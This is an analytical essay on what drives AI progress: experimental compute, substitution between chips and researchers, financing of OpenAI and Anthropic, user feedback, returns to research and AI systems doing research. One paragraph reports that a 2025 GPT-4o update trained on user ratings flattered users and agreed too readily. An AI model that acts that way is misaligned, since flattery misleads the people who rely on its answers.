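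Developers spend heavily on these tests. The 10 per cent estimate for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research cost was spread over several years, and Epoch AI counted it as $2 billion for 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs behind released models cost about $500 million in total, out of $5 billion for all research and development compute. One of those models was GPT-4.5, which it thinks took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

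Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese developers spent only a minority of their research and development compute spending on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings and found that the share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, which had a budget of $216 million, and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which had a budget of $141 million.

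A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model. When Denain and Wu leave out the training of MiniMax's video models, its share falls to 12.2 per cent, though they consider that a lower bound.

The other 80 to 90 per cent includes producing synthetic training text and training models that the companies never released, as well as research on algorithms. The shares measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

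### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Heavy spending on experiments shows that developers value them, but it doesn't show how much progress they would lose with fewer experiments. That depends on whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. They are complements if every idea eventually needs a large test, because extra researchers would then mostly wait for chips.

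Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research effort, R, uses experimental compute, E, and staff, S:

R = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ · S^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows when staff increases and compute stays the same, with γ at 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

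| σ | Ten times the staff | A hundred times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3x | 30x |

When σ is 0.5, no increase in staff can more than double research effort. The value of σ therefore strongly affects whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee as chips become cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds. In the paper's first specification, which measures research compute in arithmetic operations, σ is 2.58, so compute and staff are strong substitutes.

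The second specification measures research compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. Larger models need larger experiments, so a company can buy many more chips without being able to run more of these experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that compute and staff are perfect complements.

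The results are opposite because the price of compute fell by one measure and rose by the other. Compute became much cheaper per operation relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could substitute for staff. But models grew so fast that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with people.

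It isn't clear which specification is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. If better data made the first specification yield complements instead of substitutes, that result would also be hard to reconcile with the fact that developers keep buying so many chips. Compute per employee has grown enormously, so under that result extra chips should by now be almost useless. The second specification avoids this problem, since the number of near-frontier experiments may have grown very little.

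The data are also weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were higher but constant, the estimates of σ would stay the same. But a constant ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second specification has almost no variation in one of its two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

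They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as similar. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first specification gave a σ of 0.89. A value below 1 suggests that labour and compute are complements, though this estimate is not clearly different from 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a developer could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

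### What slower compute growth might do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers what would follow if algorithmic progress depended only on experimental compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. Time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

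They start with two assumptions. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, A × T. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how people produce ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ describes how much it helps, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run:

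growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g, then:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, ε must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

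To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On a log-log plot, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers don't consider two model families decisive evidence.

For future compute, the study used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press. In these projections, growth continues at about its earlier rate until around 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Faster growth in time horizons since the study would bring these dates forward.

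The slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If compute growth halves three years from now, a milestone four years away on the old trend will have one year of progress left. That progress will now take two years, so the milestone will arrive a year late. A milestone eight years away will have five years of progress left and will arrive five years late.

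The main result follows from the assumption that researchers, human or AI, don't limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out rapid progress from AI doing research on a fixed supply of chips. They also tried a version in which the number of human researchers affects algorithmic progress and keeps growing at its old rate. In that version, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. It still doesn't count AI systems as researchers.

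It is uncertain whether the slowdown will happen. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The forecast doesn't have growth slowing until around 2028, so this increase doesn't test it. Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A developer's compute can't grow faster than the world's supply forever, because the developer would need an ever-larger share of that supply.

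### How far can compute and research be separated?

The MIT group's estimates allow a rough test of how much the gains from better algorithms depended on compute. All the algorithmic progress up to 2023 yields an estimated gain of only about 20x for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of notable models in 2013 on the trend the group uses. The same progress yields 3,360x for a run of the size typical in 2023. The extra factor of 168 required both the new algorithms and the larger runs.

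Training compute grew about 5.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2023, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic gains that are available even in small runs account for about an eighth, and the extra gain from using the new algorithms at scale accounts for a little over a fifth. Compute's share is 66 per cent if we credit that extra gain to algorithms and 87 per cent if we credit it to compute. No measurement can decide between the two, because the extra gain requires both the new algorithms and the added compute.

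In the time-horizon model, algorithms improve every year, and a researcher who subtracted the effect of larger training runs would attribute a substantial share of progress to algorithms. But if experimental compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero. This makes it even harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute, because algorithms can account for a large share of progress while depending on growing compute to keep improving.

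The effects of algorithms and compute are easier to separate for small changes. If a researcher finds a method that saves 5 per cent of training compute in this year's models, the relevant questions are whether it works at the scale developers use now and how many experiments it took to find. Answering them doesn't require knowing how algorithms would have developed without a decade of growth in compute.

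## How much do AI products set the pace, through money and through feedback?

AI products bring in money from customers and investors, which can help pay for the chips that training runs and experiments need. Developers also learn from how people use these products where their models fail. A developer with a rich parent company could have the money without this feedback, so the two effects need separate evidence.

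### What growth in compute consists of

Training compute can grow when chips get faster, developers use more of them, or training runs last longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for the largest models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41x | about a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69x | about two-fifths |
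| Longer training runs | 1.53x | about a third |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year. Epoch AI gets 4.2x when it measures training compute directly, and attributes the difference to missing data for some models.

The figure for faster chips measures only speed, and a faster chip may cost more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and finds that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, increase their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. On a log scale, about two-thirds of the growth in the computing power they can buy therefore comes from spending and one-third from better chips. This split is rough, because the two rates multiply to only 2.2x a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

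Spending matters even more for the leading developers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4x a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x a year. Combined with chips becoming 30 per cent better value each year, that gives 3.9x, so spending explains about four-fifths of the increase.

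Developers will soon be unable to increase training compute by making training runs longer. A run that takes years would miss the better chips and algorithms that appear after it starts, and Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow by about 2.7x a year instead of 4.2x. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to buy chips faster, which would make them more dependent on revenue and investors.

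### Who pays for the chips?

AI companies report their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Part of the August total, including $65 billion for Anthropic, comes from press reports. The total also combines two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

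Anthropic later disclosed its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which fits the earlier press reports. Quarterly results in such filings are usually unaudited.

Investment is far larger than revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' AI capital spending in 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI expects the total for all companies to approach $1 trillion a year. That is more than nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But those two companies and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the spending doesn't depend on their customers alone. Much of the remaining compute goes to other services, such as the systems that choose posts and adverts on social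 media.

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the balance between customers and investors can change. Epoch AI, drawing on projections that *The Information* reported, gives a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Spending was therefore about $9.7 billion, and investors covered more than half of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs. (The company's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes much of that to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives, which aren't spending.)

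Customers now pay for most of the compute Anthropic uses, but investors still pay in advance for the compute it will use next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic. The company announced the project in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders committed much of the money before its revenue surged.

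This debt includes $34.5 billion for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that promise, and 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Lenders were therefore willing to risk money on Anthropic's future revenue, but they lent much more, at lower rates, when an established company shared the risk.

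Anthropic was also due to raise about $79.4 billion from shareholders in its November 2026 flotation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic can keep those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep supplying money.

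### How money feeds back into capability

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as the number of human researchers. Three terms must add up to more than one:

core feedback loop + indirect economic loops + direct economic loops > 1

In the core feedback loop, more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The two economic terms cover the effects of the revenue that more capable AI earns. This revenue pays for training compute and data in the indirect loops, and for compute to run experiments and AI systems that do research in the direct loops.

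Each term is a product of elasticities. For the indirect loops, it is:

ε(revenue, capability) × [ε(capability, training compute) + ε(capability, data)]

Here ε(revenue, capability) is the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, and so on. Suppose 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 1 per cent, 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more data raises it by 0.1 per cent. The indirect loops then contribute 1 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.5. If the core loop and the direct loops contribute 0.2 each, the total is 0.9, and progress doesn't accelerate by itself. If 1 per cent more capability raised revenue by 1.5 per cent instead, the contribution of the indirect loops would rise to 0.75 and that of the direct loops to 0.3. The total would be 1.25, and progress would keep accelerating.

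These numbers are invented. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their own calibration, partly because they expect those loops to work more slowly, but they think the loops obviously already operate within individual companies. The strength of the loops depends heavily on how revenue responds to capability, which is hard to measure. You and Bye point out that revenue grows both because models improve and because more people start using existing models. Dividing revenue growth by capability growth would attribute all of it to better models and make the loops look too strong.

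A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, for example with a better coding assistant. It can then buy more chips, but the rival can buy fewer, so the field as a whole may have no more compute than before.

Revenue that is new to the whole industry does add compute, but a single product improvement adds very little. Suppose an improvement brings in $100 million that nobody would otherwise have earned, and all of it goes into chips and data centres. That is 0.01 per cent of $1 trillion. If the world's AI compute triples every year, 0.01 per cent more compute puts the world about 48 minutes ahead. If investors responded by adding nine dollars for every dollar of revenue, the gain would be eight hours. The effect is larger for a single leading developer. The same $100 million is 0.2 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, which at 4x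 annual growth puts it about half a day ahead. A product would have to change investors' view of the whole industry, as many people think ChatGPT did, to have a much larger effect.

### Do investors wait to see returns?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. But larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer before each decision.

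| Size of compute investment | Main constraint | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

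Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, although the article once gives eight months. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at 2.2x a year, Epoch AI's estimate at the time, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. The longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

Events since then have weakened the part of the argument about investors. OpenAI's compute spending was set to triple in 2026, and lenders financed Anthropic before it had earned the revenue that would repay them. Commitments this large let companies start several stages of construction before earlier ones have earned anything.

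Building times are harder to avoid, though some projects have shortened them. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Since Colossus opened in 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That doesn't look like a slowdown, but the largest projects may not yet have reached the stage that requires new chip factories.

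Leading developers have also increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double each year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

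### Memory, power and competition for chips

More spending can't immediately increase the supply of parts for AI chips. In 2025, the main bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The memory supplies data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and packaging joins the two. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in 2026. That rise is consistent with a shortage, but it could also mean that each chip contains more memory.

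Power is another constraint. The five data centres in Anthropic's debt-financed project need 1.43 gigawatts for their computing equipment alone, about as much as a large power station produces. Epoch AI notes that sites with a large grid connection and the necessary permits are much scarcer than empty land, which is one reason Anthropic's project involves several developers. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build.

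When chips are scarce, a successful product can take compute away from research in the short term, because the developer has to choose between serving customers and running experiments. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, even though newer chips were better value. Anthropic responded by taking on $5 billion of compute through short-term contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this capacity cost much more than multi-year contracts and was a main cause of the quarter's loss. Product revenue helps research later, once it has paid for new data centres.

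### How developers train on feedback

Chatbots ask users for feedback through features such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or requests to compare a new answer with the previous one. Developers can use people's ratings in RLHF. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how a developer uses ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate other answers, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. OpenAI valued such ratings enough to run a feedback competition when it launched ChatGPT.

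Developers can also learn from what users do. Cursor, a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025, Cursor reported that it had trained this model on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. User feedback clearly improved the timing and content of the model's suggestions, but these results don't show that the model became better at solving hard problems, which matters more for timelines.

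Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the new signal had weakened an existing one that limited flattery. People like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can raise satisfaction without making answers more accurate.

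A SiliconANGLE commentator (2026) calls ChatGPT's free version "data-collection infrastructure", which is an opinion about OpenAI's motives. The amount of data is a poor guide to its value, because a developer learns almost nothing from the millionth complaint about the same fault. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a paper by researchers collaborating with eBay, argues that user feedback can be cheaper and more representative than ratings from trained annotators. It also finds that a lack of standards limits how much companies use this feedback to fine-tune models.

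The economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) describe a feedback loop based on data, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their indirect term. More capable AI increases economic activity, and the data this generates make AI more capable. For a single company, economic activity means revenue. In the invented example above, a 10 per cent improvement in capability would raise revenue and eventually data, both by 10 per cent, and the extra data would raise capability by another 1 per cent. The loop through data therefore has a strength of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The loop through training compute is four times as strong.

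The result depends on the assumed elasticity of capability with respect to data, 0.1, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the quantities that still need estimating. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. One of the forecasters moved his own estimate later, partly because he thought a data shortage might slow progress.

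### Do developers with fewer customers fall behind?

Z.ai's progress suggests that product experience is not decisive, since developers with few customers would otherwise be far behind. You and Bye put the revenue run rate of each dedicated developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of those two companies' combined total. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose parameters are published for anyone to use, matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

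Z.ai also has much less compute than the leaders, which should put it further behind. Its gap of about half a year therefore suggests that a lab can stay fairly close without a large product or a huge budget. But this result covers only cyber tasks, and experience with customers may matter more for everyday office work. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of that experience, because a free app can generate plenty of feedback while earning little.

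The strongest reply is that followers can copy leaders. By distilling a leader's model, a small developer can benefit from what the leader learned from its customers without having those customers. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation of its models, and it is unclear how much of its revenue comes from developers who buy access for this purpose. If followers depend on copying, the small gap between them and the leaders shows how quickly the benefits of experience spread, rather than how fast the leaders would have advanced without their products.

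Anthropic's rise is harder to explain by copying, because its models have been among the best. At the start of 2025, its annualized revenue was about $1 billion, while OpenAI had more than five times as much and a far larger consumer product. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue was higher than OpenAI's, though its accounting method exaggerates the difference. OpenAI's much greater experience with consumers didn't keep it ahead. But Anthropic's experience may have been more useful, because much of the recent growth in demand came from coding, where developers can check whether a program works without relying on users' opinions.

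## How much do researchers contribute, human and AI?

To turn money and chips into better algorithms, somebody has to come up with ideas, test them and work out why they fail. Until recently, only people did this work. AI systems now do a growing part of it, so a company can increase its research effort without hiring anyone.

### How many people develop AI?

Estimates of the number of AI researchers range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, depending on who is included. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, spoke of hundreds of people improving the best models at the leading laboratories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world. They start from the total attendance at 14 major AI conferences in 2023, which was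 63,000. Their estimate is higher than that because most researchers went to none of these conferences, though some people went to several. Most of the researchers in this larger estimate don't work on the most capable models.

Whole companies employ thousands of people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's finding that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, which matches the Epoch AI growth rate given earlier. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise reports that at some developers staff at least doubles each year, while the capital they receive triples.

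OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026). That is a little slower than its earlier growth. The new jobs are in sales and product development as well as engineering and research, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the hiring to a push to win business customers. Total staff could therefore nearly double while the number of researchers grows much less.

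Comparisons between companies are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and compute, leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data. It counts only Google's main AI division, while its total for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside that division. Growth at one company also may not be growth in the field, since a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI adds to OpenAI's headcount but not to the world's supply of researchers.

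Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about a third of the cost of training models was researchers' pay. That share has probably fallen, because spending on compute has grown faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute is now the company's largest expense, according to *Anthropic's IPO* in Daily Sabah.

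A rough calculation suggests that pay has become a small share of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and compute. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies about 5,300 employees. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee. If the average employee cost $1 million a year, staff would make up about 12 per cent of the combined spending. The share within research would be higher, because much of the compute serves customers.

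### More people and harder ideas

The forecast of compute slowdowns described earlier used a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it with the number of researchers, L, in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. It is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. For example, two companies that keep their results secret may both spend a month testing the same change to the Transformer. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, and ten people need about three months to do what one person does in ten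 months.

The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Old ideas give researchers better tools, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ / A^β, so if β is above zero, the same team achieves slower percentage growth as algorithms improve. Each doubling of efficiency halves that rate if β is 1 and cuts it by about 29 per cent if β is 0.5.

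Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied this effect outside AI in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth required more and more research effort, so the growth rate per researcher fell.

Progress can still be fast when research productivity falls. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that each time cumulative spending on chip research doubled, the cost of computing power halved about seven times. For graphics processors, which include most AI chips, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. They think both figures may be too high, because costs also fell as chip factories gained experience and produced in larger volumes.

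### Measuring the return to research

The ratio λ/β, which linked growth in compute to growth in efficiency in the earlier forecast, also measures how much research effort achieves. Researchers can estimate it while growth is steady, even if they don't know λ and β separately:

return to research = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If the return is 1, permanently raising research effort by 1 per cent eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent better than they would otherwise have been.

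Research effort includes experimental compute and AI systems as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They estimate that staff and experimental compute each grow about 3x a year, so their combined effort grows 3x a year whatever their shares. They use Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency also grows 3x a year. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

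Other published growth rates for efficiency give very different returns.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return if research effort grows 2x a year | 3x | 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The dates don't match perfectly either, since the 3x efficiency figure stops in 2023 and most of the staff and chip figures are more recent.

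Eth and Davidson use a closely related measure, r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. When both grow steadily, r equals the return to research. They collected estimates for several kinds of software, mostly from earlier work at Epoch AI.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
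| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For image recognition, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The researchers measured effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, so a student with one paper counts as much as someone who has spent a career in the field. The estimate for algorithms in general is even less reliable. Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is about 7 per cent a year.

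Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. It allows for post-training and new capabilities, which the efficiency figures miss. Two years earlier, Davidson had called the image recognition results borderline. The second doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the first.

These estimates may credit people with gains that came from compute. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year while a company's staff doubles and its experimental compute quadruples. Measured against staff alone, the return to research is 1.6. If staff and compute matter equally, the combined input grows about 2.8x a year, and the return is just under 1.1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that growing computing power may have been the main cause of the gains. The return of 1 better describes what developers gain from hiring and buying chips together than what they would gain from hiring alone.

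### What if the workforce stopped growing?

Staff numbers can't keep growing at the recent rate for long. If OpenAI had 4,500 employees and grew 2.5x a year, it would have about 440,000 after five years, roughly the number of people now doing AI research worldwide.

The next table shows what the Jones model implies if all research effort, including compute and AI systems, stopped growing. Efficiency starts at 1, having grown 3x a year until then. The return to research is 1 in the last two columns.

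| Years after effort stops growing | If effort kept growing | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 2 | 9x | 3.2x | 4.4x |
| 3 | 27x | 4.3x | 7.0x |
| 5 | 243x | 6.5x | 14x |

Progress continues, but most of the gain over five years disappears. The last two columns differ even though the return to research is the same in both, so that return doesn't fully determine how quickly progress would slow. Progress slows less when β is small, because past discoveries then make new ones only slightly harder.

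A hiring freeze would slow progress less if experimental compute kept growing. If staff account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, research effort would grow about 2.1x a year instead of 3x. With a return of 1, algorithmic progress would gradually slow to about 2.1x a year too. The slowdown would be worse if more chips couldn't make up for a shortage of people.

### Skill and experience

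A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a researcher with ten years' experience, which is a serious problem when a company grows quickly. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two-thirds of its employees joined within that year. Many of them won't yet know which experiments their colleagues have already tried. If the average newcomer is less productive than existing staff, research effort grows more slowly than headcount.

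Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. It is especially valuable when chips are scarce. Suppose one researcher finds a useful improvement in one of every ten experiments and another in one of every twenty. The second would need twice the compute to find as many.

Skill also affects how much people learn from each experiment. Davidson points out that researchers sometimes find a subtle bug only after a long run, or let an experiment continue after they have their answer. More careful planning and closer supervision would save compute in both cases.

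Some skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and rarely write down. An engineer may recognise the early signs that a training run will fail without being able to give a rule for it. When she changes jobs, her new employer gains this knowledge, and her old employer keeps whatever she taught her colleagues. Her move adds nobody to the field, but it can help a second company make the same advance sooner.

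A few people may also matter far more than the rest. If 20 people in a laboratory of 1,000 produce half of its useful ideas, each of them contributes as much, on average, as 49 of the other researchers. Hiring another 100 ordinary researchers would then increase the laboratory's output of ideas by about 5 per cent, even with no duplicated effort, while losing four of the 20 would cut it by 10 per cent.

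Published headcounts don't show whether research is this concentrated. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. Eth and Davidson conjecture that most AI researchers may not be talented enough to contribute much to the most advanced models. If they are right, growth in the number of people who can contribute matters more than total hiring, and a shortage of such people may limit progress sooner than headcounts suggest.

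### AI systems as extra researchers

AI could relieve a shortage of researchers because a company can run many copies of the same model. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years.

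A copy doesn't necessarily do as much work as a human researcher, though. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Copies may also duplicate each other's work. Eth and Davidson expect this to happen less than it does among people, since copies can share databases and coordinate more easily. But copies of one model may be more likely than different people to have the same ideas.

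Eth and Davidson imagine a company where AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run its AI researchers with half the computing power, so it can run two on the same chips. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling of efficiency is.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
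|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rises quickly | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Difficulty rises slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

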